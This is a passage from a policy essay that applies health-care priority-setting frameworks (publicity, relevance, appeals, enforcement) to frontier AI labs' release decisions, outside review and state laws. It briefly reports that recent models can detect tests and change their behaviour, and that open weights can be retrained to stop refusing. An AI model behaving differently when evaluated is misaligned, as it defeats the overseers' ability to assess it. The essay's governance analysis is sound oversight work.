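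Labs are private companies and do not owe the public the legal duty that NICE owed Eisai, but the reasoning in that case still applies to the publicity condition. If a lab published a system card of several hundred pages and withheld only the analysis that determined its decision, the card's length would not excuse the omission under the Eisai standard.

The case also shows why it matters whether outsiders can rerun an analysis. METR tried other assumptions with the benchmark index and published the range of results, so readers know how much the choice of method matters. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can do the same with the redacted evidence. A neutral reviewer with a working model can find a great deal, as the Liverpool academics did when their changes more than doubled the cost per QALY of eribulin. But Eisai wanted to prove NICE wrong, which gave it a strong motive to search for the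 assumption that would overturn the result. A lab that shows its evidence only to friendly or neutral reviewers misses that scrutiny.

The court did not order NICE to make the model public. Eisai needed the model to respond to a consultation and had the expertise to use it. The ruling therefore leaves room to give some people more information than others.

### A tiered arrangement

Under a tiered arrangement, outside reviewers would see everything relevant to a release, including data the lab omitted from its own report. They could rerun the main analyses and test the model themselves. Legislators and regulators would get a confidential version. The public would get the threshold, the lab's reasons, the options it rejected, any serious dissent, a summary of the evidence and a log of what was left out.

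An entry in the log might read: "The lab withheld two pages comparing the training efficiency of unreleased models because they would help competitors. The pages support the higher estimate of acceleration. The reviewer agrees with the redaction, and the lab will reconsider it in twelve months." Readers would not learn the numbers, but they would know what kind of evidence is missing and which estimate it supports. The review date prevents the lab from keeping the pages secret after its rivals have caught up.

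Anthropic has already committed to much of this. When it commissions a full outside review, it promises to redact the reviewer's copy only as needed to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions are justified and whether they affect any disagreement. It will also give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version was misleading. METR (2026) took a similar approach earlier in the year, reviewing an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and describing what the public version left out. OpenAI's framework is looser and provides only that the company may consult outside experts.

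Reviewers have had less access than the arrangement would require. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests during the November assessment, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, flagged only the redactions that METR considered relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

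Readers of the public tier could still argue about values, such as whether faster drug research justifies a slightly higher risk of a pandemic, even if they accepted every redaction. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, thinks this kind of argument matters most. Writing about algorithms used by governments, she argues that technical disclosure mainly empowers the experts who can interpret it, and that those experts have their own interests. She would rather officials justify a system by its purpose and by who gains and loses from it, in terms that ordinary people can judge.

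A lab's reasons cannot be neatly separated from its evidence. A reviewer who reports that a filter is "robust enough" is describing how the filter performed and also judging how much risk people should have to accept. The reviewer could leave that judgement to the public by reporting only the test result, for example that testers broke the filter twice in 3,000 hours.

The public loses the ability to check. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR has earned some of that trust by publicly disagreeing with Anthropic about both the February and the August risk reports. But METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected how it designed its multi-company assessment, in which participants could withdraw silently. A reviewer who needs a lab's permission to return has a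 reason to be lenient, so it matters who chooses the reviewers and who can dismiss them.

Even a fearless reviewer with complete access could be wrong. Rost warns that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, and that access to their weights and training logs does not solve this. The public summary should therefore state how much the lab's case depends on tests the model might have recognised as tests.

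These disclosures are less useful when they come late. METR's criticism of the August report appeared in November, nearly four months after the release of the models it concerned. Publication that late helps people judge a lab's record, but doesn't let them object before the release. For a model whose files anyone can download, the lab would have to publish its reasons and the log before the launch.

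## Which reasons for releasing a model could the people affected accept?

Once a lab publishes its reasons for a release, people can ask whether those reasons meet the relevance condition. A lab and a stranger who might die in a pandemic have less in common than the members of a health plan do, but both can want new technology to bring benefits without needless danger. This shared aim is a limited basis for cooperation, though it is enough to start judging which of the lab's reasons are relevant.

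### Benefits, revenue and national advantage

The benefit to users is the easiest reason to accept. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to help with medicine, science and poverty, which matter as much to strangers as to customers. But the lab has to show the benefit of this particular release. Amodei argues that the risks depend on how people build AI as well as whether they build it. If so, hopes for AI in general can't justify releasing a model in March when the lab could make it safer by May. Releasing it in March gives users two more months of whatever the model adds to the tools they already have. That could matter enormously to a dying patient, but it is worth little to most users.

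Labs also say that revenue pays for safety work. Anthropic gives a version of this reason in its policy, warning that responsible developers who paused alone would lose their ability to do safety research. A stranger benefits from that research, so she can accept the reason to the extent that the money is spent on it. American insurers had the same problem when they refused treatments to save money without specifying where the savings would go. If a lab earns a billion dollars from an early release and spends fifty million of it on safety, it is offering the stranger fifty million dollars' worth of research. She can still ask whether that research will remove more danger than the release creates.

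Most of the people affected cannot accept national advantage as a reason for releasing a model. An American may want American companies to lead, but a Brazilian has no cause to share that wish and would be just as exposed to an engineered pandemic. For her, national advantage is like the religious reasons that Daniels excluded. In the February version of its policy, Anthropic itself counted "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" among the dangers of fast progress.

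A related reason is easier for the people affected to accept. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief period in which AI can give people who defend computer systems an edge over attackers, and urges governments to help get advanced models to them. A hospital in any country could accept that reason, but it is a reason to give defenders the model first rather than to release it to everyone.

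### Small additions to a growing risk

A lab may also argue that its model adds little danger because similar models already exist. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. This reason is relevant because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

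But the baseline rises with each release. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 1% in 2021, and each new model adds 0.1 percentage points. Every lab can truthfully say that its model made almost no difference. After twenty models the chance has tripled to 3%, but no lab has had to justify the total increase.

OpenAI partly avoids this problem elsewhere in its framework. To decide whether a model has reached the High level for biological and chemical weapons, it compares the help a novice gets from the model with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. By that comparison, the twentieth model in the example would show the full two-point increase. But the fixed baseline only determines whether the model needs safeguards. When OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, it considers what other companies have released since.

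Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk other labs have already created. Williams and Freund think this lets the company signal that the risk from the whole industry is too high. A stranger needs to know both the total risk she faces and how much this model adds to it, which is the part the lab could prevent by waiting.

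Labs should also measure a model's benefits against the same baseline, which is what rival models already provide. If those models can give an attacker most of the help he wants, they can probably do the same for a medical researcher. A lab that counts all of its model's benefits but only the danger it adds will find almost any release worthwhile.

### If we don't, someone else will

OpenAI and Anthropic both have clauses about what they may do if their competitors are less careful. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom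 on safety".

The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune (2025) that the clause was a sign of exactly such a race, and that competitive pressure governed OpenAI's decisions. The conditions stop OpenAI from undercutting its rival, but they let one careless company lower the standard for everyone. Suppose OpenAI's filters withstand 1,000 hours of attack and a rival's fail after 10. OpenAI could weaken its own to 11 hours and still be more protective. Only its own judgement about the overall risk would prevent this. The clause may not survive, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework that contains it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

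Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which involve models that cross its threshold for accelerated AI progress:

- Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

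If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. It makes no promise to delay if one rival is careful and another is reckless, or if it does not know what its rivals are doing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

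OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before it may relax its own requirements, whereas Anthropic is bound to wait only if it has good evidence about its rivals. Labs seldom know much about each other's unreleased models, so a stranger has good reason to prefer OpenAI's rule.

Anthropic justified its February rewrite by the danger of pausing alone, which it called a collective action problem. This justification is hard to answer. Suppose two labs can each release a model now or spend a year improving its safeguards. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if both wait, 4% if only one releases, and 5% if both do. Each lab expects the other to release, so it would lose most of its customers by waiting and reduce the chance of a catastrophe only from 5% to 4%. Both therefore release, and everyone faces a 5% chance. Both labs would have preferred to wait together, since they would have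 kept their market share at a fifth of the risk.

Neither lab has said anything false, and what a rival will do is clearly relevant to the decision. The reason therefore passes the relevance condition for each lab, even though together they reach a result that neither would defend. The condition does not account for this because it applies to one decision-maker's reasons at a time. It also treats the rival's behaviour as independent of the first lab, when the rival is behaving that way partly because it expects the first lab to do the same.

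Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, defended the change when it came out. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and said that getting companies to pause voluntarily had never been a core goal. His main argument was that there would probably be a long period in which a lab could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. He argued that a company that paused during that period would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

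Karnofsky believed that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning", so he did not think the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma like the two in the example. If he is right, offering to stop on condition that the others do will not work, because at least one of them would rather race. But he declined to name these companies, so outsiders cannot check the claim, and much of the defence depends on it.

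There is a good case against the change. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up a promise because of what its rivals might do later. OpenAI's clause at least applies only after a rival acts. A lab that announces it will not stop alone also gives other labs more reason to expect it to continue, which strengthens their excuse for continuing. Karnofsky answered that no frontier company would have paused for long because of such a policy, so admitting this did little harm. But Anthropic's pause in November, though it was limited and how much Anthropic lost by it is unknown, shows that competition leaves a lab some room to choose.

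The original idea of these policies also let a lab take reckless rivals into account, but on stricter terms. In 2023 METR suggested that a lab might continue if its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including lobbying hard for regulation. The lab would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this wording was too dramatic for evidence that will usually be ambiguous. Anthropic's current policy has milder requirements. If the company relies partly on marginal risk while the industry as a whole poses a high risk, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what good will come of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

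The last item matters most to a stranger, who could reasonably accept the reason about rivals from a lab that is trying to make it untrue. Both companies say they are trying. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge every relevant developer's safety arguments, and OpenAI wants labs to act together while governments change their incentives. Their lobbying is better evidence of their efforts than these statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought that a draft bill leaked from Anthropic was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also noted that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. A lab therefore cannot show that its release is acceptable just by showing that it is more careful than its rivals.

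### Does "fair-minded" exclude anything?

Judging these reasons took many steps that the relevance condition does not supply. In *Beyond Accountability for Reasonableness* (2008), the philosopher Alex Friedman argued that the condition is too weak to support the rest of the framework. If "fair-minded" means only being willing to cooperate on terms one can justify, fair-minded people could accept almost any reason as relevant. If it means more, people who disagree about values will also disagree about who is fair-minded.

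Ford (2015) examined how the condition applies to exceptional cases, in which a patient asks for a treatment that the health service normally refuses. Suppose a woman says her case is exceptional because she is raising a disabled child alone. Some fair-minded people will think the child's needs are relevant. Others will think that doctors should never rank patients by their family duties, since a childless patient wants to live just as much. Each side can justify its view to the other without either changing its mind, and the condition provides no way to choose between them.

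The objection is at least as serious for labs, because a lab can usually present a bad reason as a better one. It can describe revenue as funding for safety research and national advantage as the defence of democracy, and if it wants to launch before a competitor, it can say that patients are waiting.

The condition is still useful, because a lab that gives a better reason can be held to it. If the lab cites safety research, people can ask to see the research budget, and if it cites benefits to patients, they can ask why it did not give the model to hospitals first. The condition works best against insincere reasons. It is much less useful against a sincere lab that accepts too much risk, because that lab's reasons will all be relevant and the dispute will be over how much weight each deserves.

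### A stricter test

Gabriele Badano, who criticised Daniels for relying too heavily on intuition to settle conflicts, would replace the relevance condition with a more demanding one. Decision-makers would have to look for reasons that each reasonable person can accept. This means comparing people's complaints individually instead of adding them up, and favouring whoever has the strongest. Badano wanted to protect the patient who loses out when small gains to many others add up to a greater total benefit in a cost-effectiveness calculation. Oregon's ranking of tooth capping above appendectomy would fail this test, because a person dying of appendicitis has a much stronger complaint than anyone with an uncapped tooth.

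For some releases the test gives a clear and attractive answer. If the only benefit is that subscribers save a little time, and the model is likely to get a few people killed, the subscribers' complaints about a delay are trivial beside those of the victims, however many subscribers there are.

A release that carries a small chance of a catastrophe that could kill anyone is much harder to judge. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, but would also raise the chance of survival by one in a thousand for each of 500 patients with a rare disease. Whether the people affected could accept the release depends on whether we measure their complaints before or after we know the outcome.

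One way to compare people's complaints is by the risk each person faces beforehand. A stranger can then complain that release brings a one-in-a-million chance of death, and a patient can complain that delay takes away a one-in-a-thousand chance of being saved. The patient's complaint is a thousand times stronger, so the release goes ahead, even though on average it causes 8,000 deaths and prevents 0.5. A test meant to protect individuals from the majority would here endanger everyone for the sake of a very small group.

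The other way is to imagine the catastrophe happening and judge how strong its victims' complaints would be. Someone who dies has a stronger complaint than anyone who was inconvenienced, however unlikely the death was. The test would then forbid any release that might kill someone, unless it prevented a comparable harm. It would also forbid much of ordinary life, including holiday flights, since a plane can crash into a house and kill the people inside. If the release might also save lives, the people it would kill and the people who would die without it have equally strong complaints. The test gives no answer in that case, because it does not count how many people have each complaint.

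The test also misses part of what makes a catastrophe different. The one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies exposes each person to the same risk as a pollutant that is certain to kill 8,000 people at random, so each person has the same complaint in both cases. But the catastrophe could leave no one to rebuild or have children, and many people would think that far worse than 8,000 deaths.

Badano designed the test for health budgets, where the people who lose treatment are usually few and a decision can't kill everyone. Labs could still use it to reject trivial benefits as reasons for imposing serious risks, and to make themselves consider the person with the most to lose. They would need another way to decide what chance of catastrophe is small enough.

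### Who should judge

Neither test settles which reasons should count, so the outcome depends largely on who applies them. Wong draws on the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's observation that different measures of an algorithm's fairness reflect the interests of different groups. Judges want a program to identify the people who will reoffend, while defendants don't want it to label them wrongly. Release decisions divide people similarly. A biologist notices when a filter blocks a legitimate question, and a hospital's security staff notice when an attacker gets past one.

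Wong also cites moral philosophers who hold that it is wrong, other things being equal, to impose a significant risk on people without their consent. No lab can ask eight billion people for consent, but a panel can include some of those who would bear the risk, such as people who run hospitals and water systems, and health officials from countries that have no frontier lab. It should also include patients and researchers who would gain from an early release, because a panel made up only of potential victims would have little reason to approve anything. The panel's first job is to say which of the lab's reasons its members can recognise as relevant, even if they disagree about whether to release the model.

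People on a panel have little influence if the other members hold all the power. In a study of priority setting in hospitals, Gibson, Martin and Singer (2005) found that differences of power affected who could take part effectively, and they proposed a fifth condition, empowerment. It requires decision-makers to reduce those differences as far as they can and to give participants a real opportunity to contribute. The community representatives in Mbarali often got only a day's notice of meetings, which shows why this condition is needed.

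Differences in power between staff and panel members would be greater at a lab than in a hospital. Lab staff know the model, choose which tests the panel sees, and may own shares that gain value from a release. To meet the empowerment condition, a lab would have to pay members for their time, give them an independent expert adviser, and show them the outside reviewer's findings. It would also have to let them raise their own questions, because a panel that can discuss only whether a filter is strong enough cannot object that the lab should have waited for a better one.

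Labs have some experience asking the public about their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained a small model on the results and compared it with one trained on rules its staff had written. The two sets of rules overlapped by roughly half, and the public's rules emphasized objectivity and impartiality more. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests and did about as well at language and mathematics.

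That same year OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, compared their views with its written rules for model behaviour, and changed some of the rules where the two differed.

These exercises show that a lab can collect thoughtful opinions from a large group and act on them. But all three were about how a model should behave, not whether the company should release one. The companies also chose the subject and decided what to do with the answers, so participants had only the influence the companies chose to give them. A lab risks little by taking public input on a chatbot's behavior, but it could lose months of sales if a panel rejected its reasons for a launch.

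A panel could help most by judging reasons before a lab proposes a particular launch. For instance, it could decide whether a rival's plans count as a reason for release, and what evidence of those plans a lab must produce. The lab would then find it harder to choose reasons to suit a model it already wanted to release. But if each lab had its own panel, every panel could accept the reason about rivals, and together they could approve a race that none of their members wanted. A single panel that heard from several labs could see the combined effect of their reasons.

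## Who could appeal against a lab's decision, and who would enforce the process?

Even if a panel has approved a lab's reasons in advance, the lab can apply them badly to a particular model. The appeals condition requires a way to challenge the resulting decision, and the enforcement condition requires someone to make sure the lab hears the challenge. US law now requires a version of both from health insurers, the private companies for which Daniels and Sabin devised the conditions.

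### How patients appeal against insurers

The Affordable Care Act gives patients two chances to challenge an insurer's refusal, described in the *Internal Claims and Appeals and the External Review Process Overview* (2025) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. The first is an internal appeal, in which the insurer reconsiders its own decision. The refusal letter must give the specific reasons and the standard the insurer applied, and the insurer must supply its internal guidelines free on request. The patient has 180 days to appeal and may answer any evidence the insurer relies on. If she has not yet had the treatment, the insurer must decide within 30 days, or within 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger her health.

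If the insurer stands by its refusal, the patient can ask for an external review by an independent organisation. The insurer pays most or all of the cost, but the reviewer must be chosen by random draw, rotation or another impartial method, and may have no financial, professional or family tie to either side. According to HealthCare.gov's *External Review*, the patient has four months to apply. The reviewer has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in an urgent case, and the insurer must by law accept the decision.

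External reviewers examine the medical question itself, including new information from the patient, whereas a NICE appeal panel looks only for faults in the original decision. But under the federal process, external reviewers do not hear disputes that are only about the contract's wording, so they can't add a treatment that the plan plainly excludes.

### A right that few people use

Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning that a doctor must get their approval before treating a patient. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives 2025 figures for the largest insurers. Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, Medicaid managed care serves people on low incomes, and marketplace plans are ones people buy for themselves.

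| Type of plan | Standard requests refused | Appealed refusals that insurers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% |

Insurers did not have to publish how many refusals people appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the figures for Medicare Advantage. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests that year, at least in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. So out of every 1,000 refusals, about 93 were overturned at least in part, and about 885 stood because nobody appealed them.

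Some of those 885 refusals were surely correct, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But if appeals would have reversed even one in five, more than 700,000 refusals in one year stood only because nobody challenged them.

People challenge bills even less often. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that marketplace insurers denied about 85 million claims for in-network care. Patients filed internal appeals against about 310 of every 100,000 denials and external appeals against about 7. Many of the denials were for administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim, and not worth appealing. Some patients also don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a dispute to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

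California's figures show how much the others may be missing. The *2024 Annual Report* of DMHC, the state's health plan regulator, records 5,204 closed independent reviews among 30.2 million members. About 73% of the members who asked for a review got the treatment they wanted. But in the state's separate system for injured workers, run by the Department of Industrial Relations (DIR), reviewers overturned only 10.2% of refusals in 2025. As with NICE's appeals, we can't infer from either success rate how often the original decisions were wrong.

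A right of appeal protects few people if each of them must know about it and have the energy to use it. Medicare Advantage partly avoids this problem by automatically sending a case to an independent reviewer when a plan rejects an internal appeal. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers consider the first appeal more carefully because they know this review will follow a rejection, which may help explain why they reverse more refusals than other plans do.

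Even a binding decision needs someone to enforce it. DMHC's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports a $550,000 fine on a Blue Cross plan that took 59 days to authorise home therapy after a reviewer found that a member needed it, 54 days too long. Another Blue Cross company paid $750,000 because 5,252 refusal letters had named the wrong regulator to appeal to. If no regulator had checked, both companies could have had excellent written appeals procedures and failed to follow them without penalty.

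### Who could appeal against a release

Two kinds of parties might appeal against a lab's decision. One kind is an applicant challenging a single decision that the company can easily reverse, such as a vaccine laboratory that Anthropic refuses access to Mythos. The insurers' rules would suit this kind of appeal with few changes. Anthropic would give written reasons and reconsider within 30 days, and then an outside reviewer would examine the decision.

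Deciding who may appeal against a release is harder. Everyone bears some of the risk of an engineered pandemic, so a rule that let anyone at risk appeal would let everyone appeal, including a rival that wanted to delay a competitor's launch. NICE deals with a milder version of this problem by hearing appeals only from the organisations and experts it has consulted. A lab could likewise register public health agencies, operators of hospitals and water systems, security researchers and patient groups, including some from countries without a frontier lab. Rivals could submit evidence but not appeal.

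Registration would shut out anyone who belongs to no such group, and the insurers' experience suggests that even registered groups would often miss a deadline. A public advocate with a budget and technical staff would help, because it could appeal on behalf of people who had never heard of the model. Patients already have something like this, since a state's consumer assistance programme can file an appeal for them. It would also help to make review automatic, as it is in Medicare Advantage, for any model that crosses a release threshold for the first time.

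### Grounds, and who would decide

The narrowest ground for appeal is that the lab broke its own safety framework, which is hard to prove when the framework's thresholds depend on the lab's overall judgement. A more useful ground is that the lab overlooked or misread evidence. For example, a security researcher who got past the lab's filters in an afternoon could ask the panel to weigh that result against the lab's claim that they are robust. A third ground is that the lab relied on a reason that the people affected could not accept as relevant, such as beating a competitor to market.

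Many objectors would accept the lab's evidence and reasons but still think the risk too high. Letting the panel uphold that objection would in effect hand it the release decision, but if the panel could not hear the objection at all, appellants would have to disguise it as a technical complaint. A reasonable compromise is to let the panel make binding rulings on breaches, evidence and irrelevant reasons, and to let it send a dispute about the level of risk back to the lab once, for a public reply.

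The lab's own staff could hear an appeal fastest, but they would be reviewing a decision that they or their managers had just made. Insurers also review their own decisions on appeal, and the law adds an outside reviewer because internal review is not enough. For labs, as for insurers, assigning outside reviewers at random would be the best protection against lenient ones, but it requires a pool of qualified reviewers. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its risk reports. Rotating among only two or three bodies would offer little protection. A regulator could build the pool by accrediting reviewers and paying them from a levy on labs.

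### Whether the release waits

Suppose a lab publishes its case for a release and an appeal follows:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The lab publishes its reasons, its evidence and the options it rejected |
| 14 | The deadline for appeals passes |
| 21 | The panel dismisses weak appeals and sends the rest to an outside reviewer |
| 51 | The reviewer reports, after the 30 days that Anthropic gives its own reviewers |
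| 58 | The panel decides |

This schedule is quick, given that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a single question about the pace of research. But labs also release models quickly. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 six to ten weeks later, on 9 November. If the lab released its model on day 0, the public would have been using it for 58 days by the time the panel ruled, and the lab might be about to release its successor.

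If every release had to wait for the panel, each would come about eight weeks later. The lab could still release as many models a year if reviews could overlap, so the delay would slow progress less than it first seems. The bigger problem is that a competitor outside the system would gain eight weeks on the lab with each release. Patients and researchers would also have to wait.

A lab could avoid much of the delay by publishing its case when its employees begin to use a model and letting the appeal run during the remaining tests. The panel might then finish before the lab was ready to launch. The lab would have to update its case if those tests changed anything, and employees' use carries its own risks.

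The lab could also delay a launch only when the delay matters most. Insurers already decide urgent appeals faster than others, and a panel could take 72 hours to decide whether an appeal was serious enough to hold up the launch. The panel would usually let the release go ahead if the model ran on the lab's own computers and was little more capable than the last one. If the appeal then succeeded, the panel could order the lab to strengthen the filters or restrict access. If the model crossed a new threshold, the lab would have to wait for the full decision before releasing it.

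Insurers' rules also preserve the existing position in some cases. An insurer that has approved a course of treatment must normally give the patient a chance to appeal before cutting it short, but a patient who wants a new treatment goes without it while the appeal is pending. Before a release, the people at risk are safe from the model, so preserving their position means keeping the model unreleased.

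### Published weights

No appeal can undo the publication of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. When a lab hosts a model itself, every request passes through the lab's computers, so a panel that upheld an appeal could have the lab block certain requests, close accounts or switch the model off. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the lab can do none of these things. They can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests.

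A panel could still order the lab to take the files off its website. But if 1,000 people a day had downloaded them since day 0, there would be 58,000 copies by day 58. Anyone with a copy could share it, and an attacker would need only one. Companies that had built products on the model might keep using it lawfully in countries where the ruling had no legal force.

An appeal against publishing weights is therefore useful only before the launch, and the lab should have to wait for the decision even if the panel doubts that the appeal will succeed. The lab would also need a stronger case than for a hosted release, where it can argue that it will watch for misuse and correct its mistakes. After publishing the weights, it can make corrections only in its next model.

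### What staff can do now

For now, the people best placed to object before a release work for the lab. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, with options that include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, one recipient must be a member of the board. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the reporter from retaliation and to tell the board every quarter about all reports, whether substantiated or not. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. According to its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic published an update in March 2026 that gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

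These are good protections for someone who has found a breach. But the policy leaves the release decision to the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so an employee who thinks those two have judged the risk badly may have no breach to report.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, covers some of these cases. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even when the company has followed its own rules. But the protection depends on the employee's job. An engineer elsewhere in the company who finds the same danger may have to rely on the company's promises or on general employment law.

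Whistleblowers can reveal that a lab hid a test result, but they have no special authority to say how much risk the public should bear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists support tickets and external reporting forms among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident. A hospital could use them to report that a model had helped an attacker, but they are not a procedure for contesting a planned release.

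### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest to an enforcer inside the company. Its trustees elect a majority of the board. They may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, so they do not profit directly from an early launch. Since April 2026 the company has also needed their approval for its choice of outside reviewers, and they can demand a review of all or part of a risk report. These powers reduce the danger that management will choose a friendly reviewer.

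Under Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers, a reviewing organisation must also have no financial interest in the company, and the people doing the work must have no close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic adds that reviewers should not depend entirely on continued work from companies like Anthropic. That rule is harder to meet because few organisations assess frontier models and most need access from the same small group of labs.

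The review is also badly timed for an appeal. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Anthropic's report before it goes to the board and the trust, and the company sends it to the reviewer within a week of sending it to them. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and trust consider the report, and may later require this. Because reports can be six months apart, a reviewer's comments on a model released just after one report might not arrive for about seven months, and the lab could release three more models in that time. Once a year another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

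The trustees have no procedure for hearing outsiders, and their power is limited even within the company. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, published after Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, reports that the seven co-founders hold a single share through their own company. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors. The co-founders can give away most of their wealth without losing that vote, which lapses only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

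Public shareholders will therefore have almost no power to stop a reckless release, although the lab will also be largely protected from shareholder pressure to hurry one. The trust's right to elect directors has no end date, but it can be amended. Its powers over outside review are weaker still, because they come from a policy that the board can change after consulting the trustees. The trustees could respond by electing different directors, but the new board might take office too late to affect the release.

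### Open letters

People outside the labs can complain in public. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*.

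Twelve days after the letter, Anthropic announced its pause in general releases. The letter may have added to the pressure, but no rule obliged the company to answer it, and outsiders cannot tell whether it made a difference. An appeal by a single hospital would have forced Anthropic to reply to a specific objection by a fixed date. Open letters also favour people who are already well known. The women who sued their insurers in the 1990s at least got a judge to consider each case, whether or not they were well known.

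### Four laws

Legislators have begun to impose some duties on labs. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers, compares California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect in January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audits that Illinois will require. The European Union's AI Act addresses some of the same issues.

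| Law | Main duties | Condition it mostly serves |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publicity |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Publicity |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties, with an independent audit every year from 2028 | Publicity, with some enforcement |
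| AI Act (European Union) | Assess and reduce severe risks, and answer to the European Commission | Enforcement |

SB 53 requires a lab to publish its framework, and the lab can face penalties for breaking it. A company can therefore protect itself by promising less. OpenAI designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and kept the older Preparedness Framework as a separate document. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. It leaves out the commitment to halt further development when a model reaches a critical level, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, although the attack on Hugging Face came from models still in testing. OpenAI says the new document covers baseline legal requirements, while the older one can go further. That is a sensible way to limit legal risk, but the promises an outsider would most want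 a court to enforce remain voluntary.

The fines are also small. Both California and New York allow up to $1 million for a first violation. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so any of them would pay less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first violation. A lab that expected to earn more than the fine from a month's head start would have little financial reason to comply, though it might still fear the publicity.

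Illinois's audits could make the published frameworks more reliable, because someone other than the lab will look at how it behaved. But if the auditors check only whether a lab followed its own procedures, as in Anthropic's annual review, the lab could pass every year with a framework that allowed it to take large risks.

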